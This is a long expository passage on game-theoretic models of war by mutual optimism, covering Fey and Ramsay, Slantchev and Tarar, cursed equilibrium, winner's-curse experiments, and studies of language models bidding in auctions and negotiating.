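A partition describes an agent that never rules out the true state, knows what it knows, and knows what it does not know. Fey and Ramsay kept only the first condition, which they call being nondeluded, and replaced the other two with a weaker one from Geanakoplos called nestedness. In each true state, an agent regards a set of states as possible. Nestedness requires that any two of these sets either have no states in common or that one contains the other. If both countries are nondeluded and nested, have a common prior, and fight only wars that are self-evident, there is still no equilibrium with war by mutual consent.

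A leader who ignores bad news can meet these conditions. Suppose she learns that her army is ready when it is, but when it is not, she ignores the reports and continues to think it might be. Her two sets are "ready" and "ready or not ready", and the first lies inside the second. The proof still works because the largest of an agent's sets never overlap, so averaging over them counts every state once.

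Deluded agents can go to war because each might rule out the state in which it loses. Fey and Ramsay also give an example of war between two nondeluded agents, A and B, in which A violates nestedness. A wins in state 2 and loses in states 1 and 3, and the probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 2:3:2. There is also a fourth state, in which nobody fights. A recognizes state 2 when it occurs, but in state 1 it thinks the state could be 1 or 2, and in state 3 it thinks the state could be 2 or 3. B cannot tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart.

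A therefore puts its chance of winning at 3/5 in both of the states in which it is certain to lose. B puts its own chance at 4/7. If war costs each side 0.05 and the alternative is an equal split, A expects at least 0.55 from war and B expects about 0.52, so both fight. A should have realized in state 1 that if the state were 2, it would have known. (The appendix gives the smallest settlement share for A at which B would fight as 4/7 plus B's cost. It should be 3/7 plus that cost, but the conclusion is the same.)

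Geanakoplos found the exact condition that rules out betting when the bet is common knowledge and agents are nondeluded. It must be possible to give each of an agent's sets a weight of zero or more so that, for every state in the event, the weights of the sets containing it add up to one. In the example, state 1 appears only in the set {1, 2} and state 3 only in {2, 3}, so both sets need a weight of one. State 2 is in both sets, so its total is at least two and the condition fails. This means that A gives too much weight to the state in which it wins. Nested sets always satisfy the condition, but so do some sets that are not nested. If the bet is not common knowledge, ruling it out in every equilibrium takes stronger assumptions, namely that agents are nondeluded, have nested sets, and know what they know.

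Nestedness can naturally be interpreted as imperfect memory. Geanakoplos showed that a nondeluded, nested agent can always be described as recalling a list of facts in a fixed order and sometimes stopping early. An AI agent would fit this description if it read its reports in the same order each time but sometimes ran out of room in its context window, though it might not if its search tool retrieved different reports in different situations.

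### Agents with different priors

Fey and Ramsay also proved that mistakes of this kind are interchangeable with differences in priors. Any finite game in which players share a prior but process information imperfectly has an equivalent with the same incentives in which they process it perfectly but start from different priors, and the reverse is also true. Fey and Ramsay consider the choice between the two descriptions largely a matter of taste, but they prefer to model mistakes because this explains where the different beliefs come from.

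Different priors can therefore bring back war by mutual consent. The proof shows how far apart they must be. If A and B have different priors, they may disagree about A's chance of winning even after taking into account that both are willing to fight. Replacing p_W with A's estimate in the first inequality and B's in the second, and then adding them, gives

(A's estimate given W) − (B's estimate given W) ≥ c_A + c_B

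This condition resembles the earlier one for mutual optimism, but it uses the estimates each side holds after learning from the other's willingness to fight. Different priors cannot cause a war if this learning removes the disagreement they produced.

In the two-type example, the sides could disagree about how common strong opponents are. Even a strong side that thought its opponent was almost certainly weak would still have to compare 0.4 with 0.5, because only a strong opponent would fight. But suppose each strong side started out believing that it would beat another strong side with probability 0.65. Each would then expect 0.55 from such a war. The gap between their estimates would exceed the total costs, so they would fight even if each knew exactly what the other believed.

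Milgrom and Stokey's traders could have different priors because they had already bet on those differences. Two countries usually have no such earlier round of betting, so the argument about war needs a common prior.

Both extensions still assume that each side understands the other's strategy. In Geanakoplos's model, an agent may ignore unpleasant news about the world, but it never misjudges what other agents will do in each state. A strong side makes a different mistake if it knows its own strength perfectly but doesn't consider why its opponent is willing to fight. It would value war at 0.55 and choose it, and if its opponent did the same, they would fight. Experiments are needed to find out whether people and language models make this mistake.

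## When one side can start the war alone

In Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem, either country can end a crisis by choosing to negotiate, even if its opponent would rather fight. Real countries seldom have this power, because an opponent that wants a war can attack. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar argued that the theorem's peaceful result comes from this power to refuse war and has nothing to do with beliefs. Without that power, rational agents with a common prior can go to war because of what each privately knows.

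### Two assumptions behind the peaceful result

As the two-type example showed, even a very unequal settlement survives if war requires mutual consent. Slantchev and Tarar point out that this happens even without private information. In their example, both sides know that war is worth 0.25 to each of them. The settlement gives one side only 0.2, but that side cannot fight because its opponent refuses. We would expect a war here even though neither side is uncertain, so we cannot infer from the peaceful outcome whether optimism leads to war.

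It is reasonable to assume that traders in a market can refuse a deal, because nobody can force them to accept it or charge them for turning it down. A country, however, can avoid war only by offering terms its opponent likes at least as much as fighting. Slantchev and Tarar think any model of a crisis should include this limit.

Their other objection is that the theorem's terms of peace do not depend on what either side does during the crisis, so neither side can win a concession by threatening or get worse terms by backing down. Slantchev and Tarar report that if we drop either assumption, war occurs when the sides are optimistic enough.

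The theorem's proof relies on each side being able to refuse war and negotiate instead, so both sides must prefer war, on average, in the states where they fight. If one side can start the war alone, the other may much prefer peace, and the proof no longer gives an inequality for that side.

### If either side can attack

Suppose that either side in the two-type example can start a war, and that the two sides split the prize equally if neither does. If B attacks, war happens whatever A does, so A's choice matters only if B does not attack.

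Suppose also that strong sides attack and weak sides hold back. A strong A's choice then matters only against a weak B. War would give it 0.7 and peace 0.5, so it attacks. A weak A's choice also matters only against a weak B, but war would give it 0.4, so it holds back. The same goes for B, so these plans form an equilibrium. (In the only other equilibrium everyone attacks, because an attack makes no difference if the other side is attacking anyway.)

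| Types | Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Settlement range at their estimates (A's share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | War | 0.4 | 0.4 | none |
| Only A strong | War | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| Only B strong | War | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Both weak | Peace | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

When either side can start the war alone, war breaks out three times in four. It never happened when war required mutual consent, although the types, the prior and the costs were the same and both sides used contingent reasoning. Under mutual consent, a strong side's choice affected the outcome only if its opponent was willing to fight, which suggested the strong side was less likely to win. When either side can attack, the choice matters only if the opponent holds back, which suggests a better chance of winning. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*,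 compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where bidders should allow for what winning would imply about everyone else's estimates.

This kind of reasoning can even cause a war that neither side initially thinks worthwhile. Suppose war costs each side 0.18 instead of 0.1. A strong side that has not yet considered its opponent's plans values war at 0.47, which is less than its half of the prize. If everyone else holds back, it has no reason to attack. But if it expects strong opponents to attack, its choice matters only when its opponent is weak, and war against a weak opponent is worth 0.62. So there is one equilibrium with peace and another in which strong sides attack and war breaks out three times in four. Fey and Ramsay give a similar example in which war breaks out in eight cases out of nine, although no side of any type is optimistic.

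If the cost is again 0.1 but both sides learn each other's strength before deciding, two strong sides would each value war at 0.4 and keep the peace. A strong side would still attack a weak one, because the equal split gives it less than the 0.7 it expects from war. War would therefore break out half the time. Agreeing on the odds prevents wars between two strong sides, but preventing wars between unequal sides would take a settlement that reflects the difference in strength.

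Informing only one side may not prevent war. If both are strong and only A learns this, B still values war at 0.55 and attacks. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that, in any state with mutual optimism, giving one side full information so that only the other remains optimistic leads to war, even if there would otherwise have been peace.

### A demand that risks war

A fixed equal split rules out bargaining. Slantchev and Tarar instead use a standard model in which one side makes a single offer and the other either accepts it or fights. To apply their model to the two-type example, suppose everyone knows that A is strong. B knows its own type, and A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak.

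A strong B would win half the time and values war at 0.4. A weak B would win only a fifth of the time and values it at 0.1. A therefore has two offers worth considering:

| A's offer to B | Weak B | Strong B | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Accepts, A gets 0.6 | Accepts, A gets 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | Accepts, A gets 0.9 | Fights, A gets 0.4 | 0.65 |

B accepts if it is indifferent between the offer and war. Any offer between these two offers gives a weak B more than it needs and still fails to satisfy a strong B. A offers 0.1 and accepts an even chance of war in the hope of better terms, although a larger offer would have guaranteed peace.

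The general rule is easy to derive. Let q be the probability that B is strong, and let d be the difference between a strong B's chance of winning and a weak B's. Compared with the safe offer, the low offer gains A an extra d if B is weak. If B is strong, it costs A the combined costs of war, c_A + c_B, because A bears its own cost and loses the chance to profit from B's wish to avoid one. The low offer is better when

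(1 − q) × d > q × (c_A + c_B)

In the example, d is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2, so A takes the risk whenever q is below 0.6. Slantchev and Tarar write this threshold as k = d / (d + c_A + c_B). They call A optimistic when q is no higher than k, and B optimistic when B is strong. With these definitions, war occurs exactly when both sides are optimistic.

They also reject the idea that B starts this war alone. B could have kept the peace by accepting whatever A offered, and A could have kept it by offering 0.4. Neither did, so they conclude that the war requires both sides' choices. Unlike in the 2007 theorem, though, A has to offer terms that satisfy a strong B to secure peace.

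### Proving strength by taking risks

A strong B would like A to know it is strong before A makes the offer, since A would then offer 0.4. But a weak B would also like A to think it is strong, because it would gain 0.3, so B's claim to be strong is not evidence that it is. Slantchev and Tarar's other explanation of how optimism leads to war is costly signalling, in which a side takes an action so risky that a weaker side would not copy it.

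They explain the difficulty by imagining that two people must shake hands for a trade or a war to begin. In trade, someone who offers a hand reveals that they expect to gain, and the other person can learn from this and withdraw. In a crisis, someone might offer a hand hoping that the other will make a concession instead of shaking it. The offer is informative only if a bluffer runs a real risk that the other person will accept.

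Slantchev and Tarar describe this mechanism but don't model it. We can use the two-type example to estimate how much risk the mechanism might require. In the previous version, A's lowest offer leaves a weak B no better off than war, so the risk of war would not deter B from bluffing. Suppose instead that the two sides split the savings from avoiding war equally, based on how strong A believes B is. B then gets 0.5 if A thinks B is strong and 0.2 if A thinks B is weak. Before they settle, B can mobilize its army, which starts a war with probability r.

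A weak B that mobilizes gets 0.5 if peace holds and 0.1 if war follows, so it prefers to stay quiet and accept 0.2 only if the risk of war, r, is at least 0.75. At r = 0.75, a strong B that mobilizes gets 0.425 on average, barely more than the 0.4 it would get by staying quiet, rejecting the poor offer that followed, and fighting. A strong B can therefore prove its strength only by accepting at least a three-in-four chance of war.

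Optimism can lead to war in other ways. Slantchev and Tarar note that confident leaders may take steps that commit them to fighting. When military preparations are expensive, a side that expects a weak opponent may also build forces too small to make a strong opponent back down.

Slantchev and Tarar go too far when they conclude that Aumann's theorem "evidently has no implications for the mutual optimism explanation of war." In their own model, honest estimates would reveal B's type, and A would make an acceptable offer if both sides knew it. The theorem correctly describes what would happen if the estimates became common knowledge. Slantchev and Tarar argue that behavior in a crisis may not make the estimates common knowledge, because either type can make a threat.

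### Whether a last offer could prevent the war

When a strong B rejects 0.1, A learns that B is strong. A would now rather offer 0.4 and keep 0.6 than fight for 0.4. Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that such wars happen only because the model does not let A make another offer, as it could if the two sides had a hot line.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that A's change of heart depends on there being only two types of opponent. Suppose B can be weak, moderate or very strong, with a 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 chance of winning, and that A considers the three equally likely. War costs each side 0.1. A does best by offering 0.15, which only a weak B accepts. If B refuses, A knows that it is moderate or very strong but still thinks each equally likely. If A could make one more final offer, it would choose 0.40, for an average payoff of 0.375, over 0.65, which would guarantee peace but leave A only 0.35. A very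 strong B would refuse again, and A would still have been willing to gamble just before the war. (This assumes that B did not expect another offer. A weak B that did might have refused the first one.)

They also work out what would happen if A could always keep talking. In this model, A likes the existing division, B would rather fight than live with it, and war begins only if A stops making offers after B refuses one. A never stops, because it can keep what it has by making unacceptable offers forever. Every equilibrium is therefore peaceful, and B gets nothing more. B's strength and A's beliefs about it make no difference, because B can never carry out its threat to fight.

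This is a good argument against a hot line that either side can use to postpone war indefinitely, but it does not show that a few more rounds of talks would be useless. A real deadline usually comes after several offers, and the single-offer model leaves out what the sides might learn from the earlier ones.

### Fey and Ramsay's reply

Fey and Ramsay answered in three papers, where they dropped the requirement that both sides consent to war. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), they describe their 2007 model as a thought experiment rather than a realistic picture of a crisis. They ask whether mutual optimism explains war any better under more realistic rules, and they criticize Slantchev and Tarar's definition of mutual optimism.

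One complaint is that the definition is circular. A changes its offer at the threshold k, so defining A as optimistic whenever q is below k guarantees that war requires an optimistic A. Fey and Ramsay also point out that "optimistic" means something different for each side. B is optimistic about its chance of winning the war, whereas A is optimistic about the chance that B will accept a low offer.

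Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, add that the relationship between optimism and war is the opposite of what the mutual-optimism explanation predicts. The more confident A is that B is weak, the less often A's low offer leads to war. The table shows this for three values of q in the two-type example.

| Chance that B is strong (q) | A's estimate of its own chance of winning | Gap between A's estimate and a strong B's | A's average payoff from offering 0.1 | A's best offer | Chance of war |
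|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0 |

The risk of war rises with q until A switches to the safe offer, then drops to zero. The rise occurs partly because strong opponents are rarer in the model when A is more confident, so fewer opponents reject the low offer. But in crises with a strong B, war is certain when q is below the threshold at which A switches and never happens above it, so greater confidence does make war more likely.

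The table also helps with the definition of mutual optimism as the absence of a settlement range. In the original case, with q at 0.5, A values war at 0.55 and a strong B values it at 0.4. Any share for A between 0.55 and 0.60 would satisfy both, yet they fight, because A demands 0.9. A settlement range disappears only when the gap between the estimates exceeds the combined costs of war:

(1 − q) × d > c_A + c_B

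The condition for a risky offer is the same, except that the costs are multiplied by q because A counts them only in the cases where B turns out to be strong. A therefore makes the risky offer whenever the settlement range is empty, but also in many other cases. In the example, the range is empty when q is below 1/3, while A risks war whenever q is below 0.6.

Fey and Ramsay's most basic objection is that B cannot be optimistic in this model because it knows the true odds. They say mutual optimism requires both sides to have private information, but not all of their own definitions support this. Only B has private information here, yet when q is 0.2, A values war at 0.64 and a strong B values it at 0.4, which adds up to more than the prize. It may be odd to call B's correct estimate optimistic, but no division of the prize would give both sides as much as they expect from war.

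Fey and Ramsay also analyze the case where A has a little private information too. With some tiny probability, A is slightly stronger or weaker than usual, and only A knows. They assume that B attributes an unexpectedly tough demand to the type of A with the most to gain from making it, usually the stronger one. War then no longer happens exactly when B is strong, because a weak B must sometimes fight as well. If a weak B never fought, a slightly stronger A could reveal its strength by asking for a little more, and the ordinary A would want to copy it.

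Fey and Ramsay conclude that a model in which only one side has private information does not approximate one in which both do. But they say that the weak B's chance of fighting approaches zero as A's private information shrinks to zero. So giving A a little private information overturns the claim that only a strong B ever fights, but barely changes the predicted frequency of war.

### When both sides have private information

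The 2016 paper tries several definitions of mutual optimism, including that both sides are strong, their estimates of their own chances add up to more than one, or no settlement range exists. No definition makes mutual optimism both necessary and sufficient for war. In the version of the two-type example where either side can attack, these three definitions are met only when both sides are strong. Two of the three wars there are between a strong side and a weak one, so mutual optimism is not necessary.

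Bargaining does not remove the problem. If A makes one offer, both sides have private information, and war costs each side only 0.05, then a strong B rejects every offer that either type of A makes in equilibrium. It therefore fights a weak A even though both estimate A's chance of winning at 0.35. Fey and Ramsay prove this for costs below a quarter of a strong side's advantage over a weak one, a limit of 0.075 in the example. The original cost of 0.1 is above that limit, but they say a longer argument shows that mutual optimism is still not necessary for war, given their assumption about how B interprets tough demands.

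They also study a model with a continuous range of strengths, in which each side's chance of winning varies between 1/4 and 3/4 and war costs each side 0.1. No settlement range exists for 2% of the possible pairs, but about three-quarters of all pairs go to war in the equilibrium they derive. The stronger A is, the more it demands to show its strength, and slightly weaker types are tempted to copy it. So B often rejects A's demands even when B is not especially strong. Some pairs make peace even though their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one.

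Two optimistic sides can keep the peace even though either can attack, but an example of this needs a third type. In one from Fey and Ramsay (2011, 2019), each side has a new offensive weapon, only a defense against it, or neither, with equal probability. The weapon gives a 0.9 chance of beating a side that has neither but a 0.3 chance against a side with the defense. All other matchups are even. War costs each side, say, 0.05, and the alternative is an equal split.

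A side with the defense does not attack, even though its average chance of winning is about 0.57 and so it values war at about 0.52. Its advantage comes entirely from fighting sides that have the weapon, and those sides attack anyway. Its choice matters only when it faces the other two types, and against them it values war at 0.45. Two sides that both have the defense therefore remain at peace, although their values of war add up to more than the prize.

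The 2019 paper extends part of this to any game in which either side can start a war and the settlement does not depend on their actions. If at least one type of one side prefers war to the settlement it expects, every equilibrium in which the sides do not randomize carries some risk of war. If no type does, a peaceful equilibrium exists. Whenever an equilibrium without randomizing includes war, some of the wars occur without mutual optimism.

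The last result follows from the same kind of averaging as the 2007 theorem. Suppose there were mutual optimism in every state where war occurred. Each side would then prefer war on average over all the states it considered possible. It must prefer peace in the peaceful states, since otherwise it would have attacked, so its preference for war must come from the states where they fight. Both sides would therefore expect to gain from fighting on average over all the states with war. That is impossible because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Fey and Ramsay show that the result still holds for agents that ignore bad news in the limited way their 2007 theorem allowed.

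### What remains in dispute

Both pairs of authors accept that private information can lead fully rational sides with a common prior to fight. They also agree that stronger sides are more likely to fight and that a demand can cause a war even when there is a settlement both sides would accept. The 2007 result is consistent with all of this because it applies only when each side can refuse to fight and the terms of peace do not depend on what the sides do.

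They disagree mostly about whether to call this war by mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar use the name for wars in which high expectations lead one side to demand too much and the other to refuse. Fey and Ramsay reserve it for a condition that we can define before knowing who will fight, and then ask whether that condition is necessary and sufficient for war. They compare this to finding a light on in an office that two students share. Both students may be there, but either could have turned on the light alone, so the presence of both does not explain why the light is on.

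The analogy suits a war that one strong side starts against a weak one. It is less convincing for a war between two strong sides, which would not happen if both knew the truth. A cause also does not have to be necessary or sufficient for its effect, as smoking causes lung cancer but is neither. Fey and Ramsay softened their conclusion from "not a valid explanation for war" in 2011 to "at best a partial explanation" in 2016, and the later wording fits their results better.

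If the forecasting agents shared their information, this would prevent every war in the single-offer version, because A would know how much to offer, but only the wars between two strong sides in the version with an equal split.

### Looking for a cause that does not depend on the rules

All these results depend on who can attack, who makes offers, and when talks end. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (*Games*, 2019) tries to explain where optimism comes from without specifying any of these. It considers leaders who know how often each kind of opponent occurs and how often they would win, but ignore the connection between the two, which the paper calls informational naivety.

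In its simplest model, each side is equally likely to be rich or poor. Under peace, each side keeps its own resources, and after a war the winner takes everything, minus the cost of the war. Equally rich sides have even chances of winning, while a rich side usually beats a poor one. Suppose a rich side has resources worth 1, a poor side has none, a rich side beats a poor one with probability 0.9, and war costs the winner 0.05. A careful rich side multiplies the winnings from each type of opponent by the chance of beating it, then averages the results, and values war at about 0.92. A naive one multiplies its average chance of winning, 0.7, by the average winnings, 1.45, and gets about 1.02, because it ignores that richer opponents are harder to beat. Peace is worth 1 to a rich side, so only the naive one prefers war.

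The paper proves that naivety always makes a side overestimate the expected value of war if stronger opponents are harder to beat and offer larger winnings. The error is the covariance between the chance of winning and the winnings, so it disappears if the winnings are the same against every opponent. In the two-type example the prize is always worth 1, so a naive side would value war correctly. The paper's explanation would apply better to two agents fighting over each other's computing resources than to a dispute over a fixed piece of territory. This optimism also differs from the kind Blainey described, because a naive leader estimates the average chance of winning correctly and overestimates only the expected gain.

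*A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* acknowledges that a model without rules cannot make testable predictions about behavior. It then adds a simple contest in which both sides choose how much effort to put into fighting. Naive sides put in more effort than careful ones if victory involves no losses, but less if those losses are large enough.

The related mistake of ignoring what an opponent's choice reveals can cause a war when both sides must agree to fight, but it can prevent one when either side can start it alone. For example, if war costs 0.18 and either side can attack, strong sides that make this mistake will keep the peace, while strong sides that reason correctly may attack because each expects the other to.

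## Experiments on whether people and language models learn from the other side's willingness

Winning an auction suggests that the other bidders thought the prize was worth less, and bidders who forget this pay too much, a mistake called the winner's curse. A strong side makes the same mistake if it agrees to a war without asking why its opponent is willing to fight. Economists have measured for decades how often people make this mistake, and a few recent experiments have tested language models in similar situations.

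### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin defined the mistake precisely in *Cursed Equilibrium* (2005). A fully cursed player knows how often opponents take each action and how likely each state of the world is, given the player's own information, but treats the two as unrelated, as if opponents' actions did not depend on what they know. A partly cursed player gives this mistaken belief a weight of χ, between 0 (no error) and 1 (fully cursed), and the correct belief a weight of 1 − χ.

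Suppose war in the two-type example requires both sides' consent, and only strong sides choose it. A fully cursed strong side knows that half of its opponents are willing to fight, but it thinks a willing opponent is as likely to be weak as strong. It therefore values an agreed war at 0.55 instead of the correct 0.4, and prefers war to an equal split. A partly cursed strong side values the war at 0.4 + 0.15χ, so it chooses war if χ is above 2/3.

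### Buying from someone who knows more

Samuelson and Bazerman (1985) used a simple purchase to study the failure to learn from the other side's willingness to trade. A company is worth v to its seller, who knows v, and 1.5v to a buyer, who does not. The buyer makes one bid, and the seller accepts if the bid is at least v. A sale could always benefit both, but acceptance means that v is no higher than the bid.

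Suppose v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the buyer bids 60. The seller accepts only if v is 60 or less, so the average company sold at that price is worth 30 to the seller and 45 to the buyer, who loses 15 on average. Any bid up to 100 loses an average of a quarter of its amount when accepted, so the best bid is zero. A cursed buyer values the company at 75 whether or not the seller accepts, and so expects to earn 15 if a bid of 60 is accepted.

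Holt and Sherman (1994) changed the range of v so that the mistake would push bids up in one version and down in another. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, compare their results with the theoretical predictions:

| Range of v | Best bid | Fully cursed bid | What people bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | Above 3.56 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | About 2.00 |
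| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | Below 0.81 |

A cursed buyer overlooks that the companies it can buy are worse than average, which is a reason to bid less. It also overlooks that a higher bid persuades the owners of better companies to sell, which is a reason to bid more. The first matters more when the range is wide, and the second when it is narrow. In the widest range, a cursed buyer who bids 3.56 expects to make about 2.06 on each purchase but makes about 0.23.

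A computer played the seller and followed a rule that the buyers knew, so doubts about the seller's rationality cannot explain these bids.

Avery and Kagel (1997) found a similar pattern in an auction with two bidders. Each saw a number between 1 and 4, and the prize was worth the sum of the two numbers. The higher bidder won and paid the other's bid. In the symmetric equilibrium, each bids twice their own number, while a fully cursed bidder bids their own number plus 2.5, the average of the other's number. Inexperienced bidders bid about 2.64 plus 1.13 times their number. Experienced bidders bid about 1.99 plus 1.34 times their number, which is nearer to the equilibrium but still closer to the cursed prediction.

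According to *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021), Eyster and Rabin estimated χ from this auction with a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.67. Nearly all of that interval is just below 2/3, the value at which a strong side in the two-type example starts choosing war. But the estimate comes from a different task, and some people are presumably more cursed than others.

Practice helps people avoid the winner's curse, but only slowly. In a laboratory experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), managers of construction firms fell for the curse as badly as students did, despite their experience of bidding for real contracts. Cohen and Li note that the curse fades only among extremely experienced bidders. Few leaders decide on war often enough to get that much practice.

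### Bets that nobody should accept

Sonsino, Erev and Gilat (2002) designed a betting game that tests the no-trade theorem, the result that people with a common prior will not bet on private information alone. Søvik (2009) ran a version with four equally likely states:

| State | Player 1's payoff if both bet | Player 2's payoff if both bet | States player 1 considers possible | States player 2 considers possible |
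|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | −32 | A, B | A |
| B | −28 | 28 | A, B | B, C |
| C | 20 | −20 | C, D | B, C |
| D | −16 | 16 | C, D | D |

The bet goes ahead only if both players choose it. Otherwise each gets 1. If the players consider only their own information, player 1 will always bet, because they expect to get 2 from the bet whichever pair of states they see. Player 2 will bet except in state A, where they know they would lose 32. In states B and C, player 2 expects to get 4.

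But if player 2 declines in state A, player 1 should decline on learning that the state is A or B, because the bet can then go ahead only in B, where player 1 loses 28. Player 2 should therefore decline on learning that the state is B or C, because the bet can then go ahead only in C. Player 1 should in turn decline on learning that the state is C or D, because player 2 would accept only in D, where player 1 loses 16. So no bet should take place in any state.

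A substantial share of Søvik's players bet in all three of these positions. Players bet least often when they saw A or B, and that rate fell by half in later rounds. Cohen and Li calculate that players with a χ below 7/8 might either bet or decline in all three positions. Their theory predicts that players with a χ of 7/8 or above will bet when they see B or C and when they see C or D, but it predicts a bet on seeing A or B only if χ is 29/30 or above. The order of the betting rates therefore fits players who are cursed to different degrees. It also fits players who reason only a few steps ahead, because declining on seeing A or B takes the fewest steps.

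Some of the bets may not have been mistakes. A player who expects the opponent to decline loses nothing by betting, because the payoff is 1 either way. Søvik therefore ran a second version in which a player who bet alone got 0 instead of 1. The betting rate in the three positions fell by 20 to 27 percentage points, but many players still bet. Those bets are harder to justify, because in this version a player should decline in every position if everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is.

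### What people find difficult

Charness and Levin (2009) replaced the seller in the company task with a card that the buyer turned over, and buyers still bid too much, so the mistake can't come only from failing to understand other people. Most of the overbidding disappeared when the experimenters presented a simpler version, with only two possible values, as a choice between lotteries. Buyers could evaluate the possible outcomes once the experimenters listed them, but had trouble working out which outcomes a bid would lead to.

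False beliefs about opponents do not seem to be the main cause either. Nagel, Niederle and Vespa (2025) had people bid against computers that copied those people's earlier bids. Cohen and Li cite this experiment as evidence against the view that cursed players are simply wrong about how each type of opponent behaves. They prefer to say that these players overlook the link between what opponents know and what the prize is worth to the players themselves.

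People seem to find the inference easier when they have seen the other side act. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) used an election in which a person's vote mattered only if the other votes were split. Many people failed to consider what a split would reveal when they had to imagine it, but did much better when they saw the other votes first. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) accounts for this difference by assuming that bidders learn from what they have already observed. It predicts only a small winner's curse in auctions where many bidders watch one another drop out as the price rises, as experimenters had found.

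A leader who decides in advance whether to fight has a harder time learning from the opponent's willingness, because it is still hypothetical. Seeing the opponent mobilize before making a final choice may prompt an inference the leader would otherwise have missed.

### The same mistake under two rules for war

*The Compromise Game* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2009) studied a dispute in which each side privately knows its own strength and chooses to fight or compromise. If both compromise, they receive equal payoffs. If either fights, the stronger side gets a high payoff and the weaker side a low one. Theory predicts that the two sides will always fight.

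To compare this rule with mutual consent, suppose that each side's strength is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1 and that the stronger side always wins. As before, the prize is worth 1, war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and peace means an equal split. A fully cursed side with strength t expects to beat a fraction t of its opponents, so it values war at t − 0.1 and chooses to fight if t is above 0.6. It uses this cutoff under either rule because it does not consider which opponents its choice would matter against.

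A rational side considers what its opponent's willingness to fight implies about the opponent's strength. Suppose either side can start the war and opponents with strength below 0.6 hold back. A side's choice then matters only against those opponents, because stronger ones will attack anyway. A side with strength 0.5 would beat five-sixths of the opponents who hold back, so it should attack. The cutoff for attacking falls to 0.36, then to about 0.22, and keeps falling until everyone attacks.

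If war requires both sides' consent, a side's choice matters only when its opponent is willing to fight, which means the opponent's strength is above 0.6. A side with strength 0.7 would beat only a quarter of those opponents, so it should settle. Repeating this reasoning raises the cutoff to 0.84, then to about 0.94, and so on until nobody is willing to fight.

| Rule | How often rational sides fight | How often fully cursed sides fight |
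|---|---|---|
| Both must consent | Never | 16% |
| Either can start the war | Always | 64% |

So the same mistake that causes wars under one rule prevents them when either side can attack. This makes the sides better off on average, because each war they avoid saves 0.2.

Carrillo and Palfrey found that people often compromised, and that they fought more when compromise paid less. This fits cursed equilibrium, but standard theory predicts constant fighting in their game, so any error would look like too much compromise. Similarly, any error in betting games looks like too much betting. Holt and Sherman's task is better evidence that people fail to learn from the other side's willingness, because bids could be too high or too low, and they erred in the direction that cursed equilibrium predicts.

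### Language models in auctions

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran auctions among copies of five language models. In one type of auction, the prize was worth the same amount to every bidder, between 20 and 29, and each bidder saw that value with a random error of up to 20 in either direction. Each bidder could bid only once and was told to maximize expected profit. Like people, all five models deviated further from the theoretical benchmark when the winner paid its own bid than when it paid the second-highest bid.

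The most informative result is for GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering. In sealed-bid auctions where each bidder knew the prize's value to itself, GPT-5-mini's bids differed from the benchmark by less than 1.4% on average. When bidders had to estimate a common value, its bids deviated by 30% if the winner paid its own bid and by 15% if the winner paid the second-highest bid. Shah and colleagues calculate the deviation differently in the two settings, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, we would expect this contrast from a model that calculates well but fails to account for what winning implies about the other bidders' estimates. The contrast might also arise because the best bid is harder to calculate when the value is uncertain.

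For GPT-4o, Shah and colleagues also report how much the winners gained or lost:

| Bidders | Average profit, winner pays own bid | Winners who profited | Average profit, winner pays second-highest bid | Winners who profited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

Losses grow with the number of bidders, as the winner's curse implies, because the highest of seven estimates is usually further from the truth than the highest of four. But failing to infer from a win that one's estimate was probably too high may not explain the whole loss. If the prize in these auctions was also worth between 20 and 29, then in auctions where the winner paid its own bid, the average winner among seven bidders paid about 30, more than the prize could be worth. Even a fully cursed bidder would not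 bid that much if it took the range into account. GPT-4o probably also relied too heavily on its own noisy estimate.

The newest of the five models dates from August 2025, so current systems may do better.

### Language models in negotiations and simulated conflict

Bargaining experiments test a different kind of inference. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, in which each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. An offer might reveal something about the other side's limit, but it did not change what the item was worth to the model receiving it. The other side's willingness to trade was therefore never bad news about the item's value, whereas in a no-trade theorem it is.

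Bergemann and colleagues note that general-purpose models sometimes accept prices beyond their own limits and fail to walk away when no price could suit both sides. An experiment on no-trade reasoning would have to rule out these simpler failures. They also trained two smaller models. Imitating example negotiations taught the models to hold out for better terms, while reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, led them to close more deals on worse terms. If training makes an agent eager to agree, even a perfectly rational opponent can learn little about its private information from its willingness to deal.

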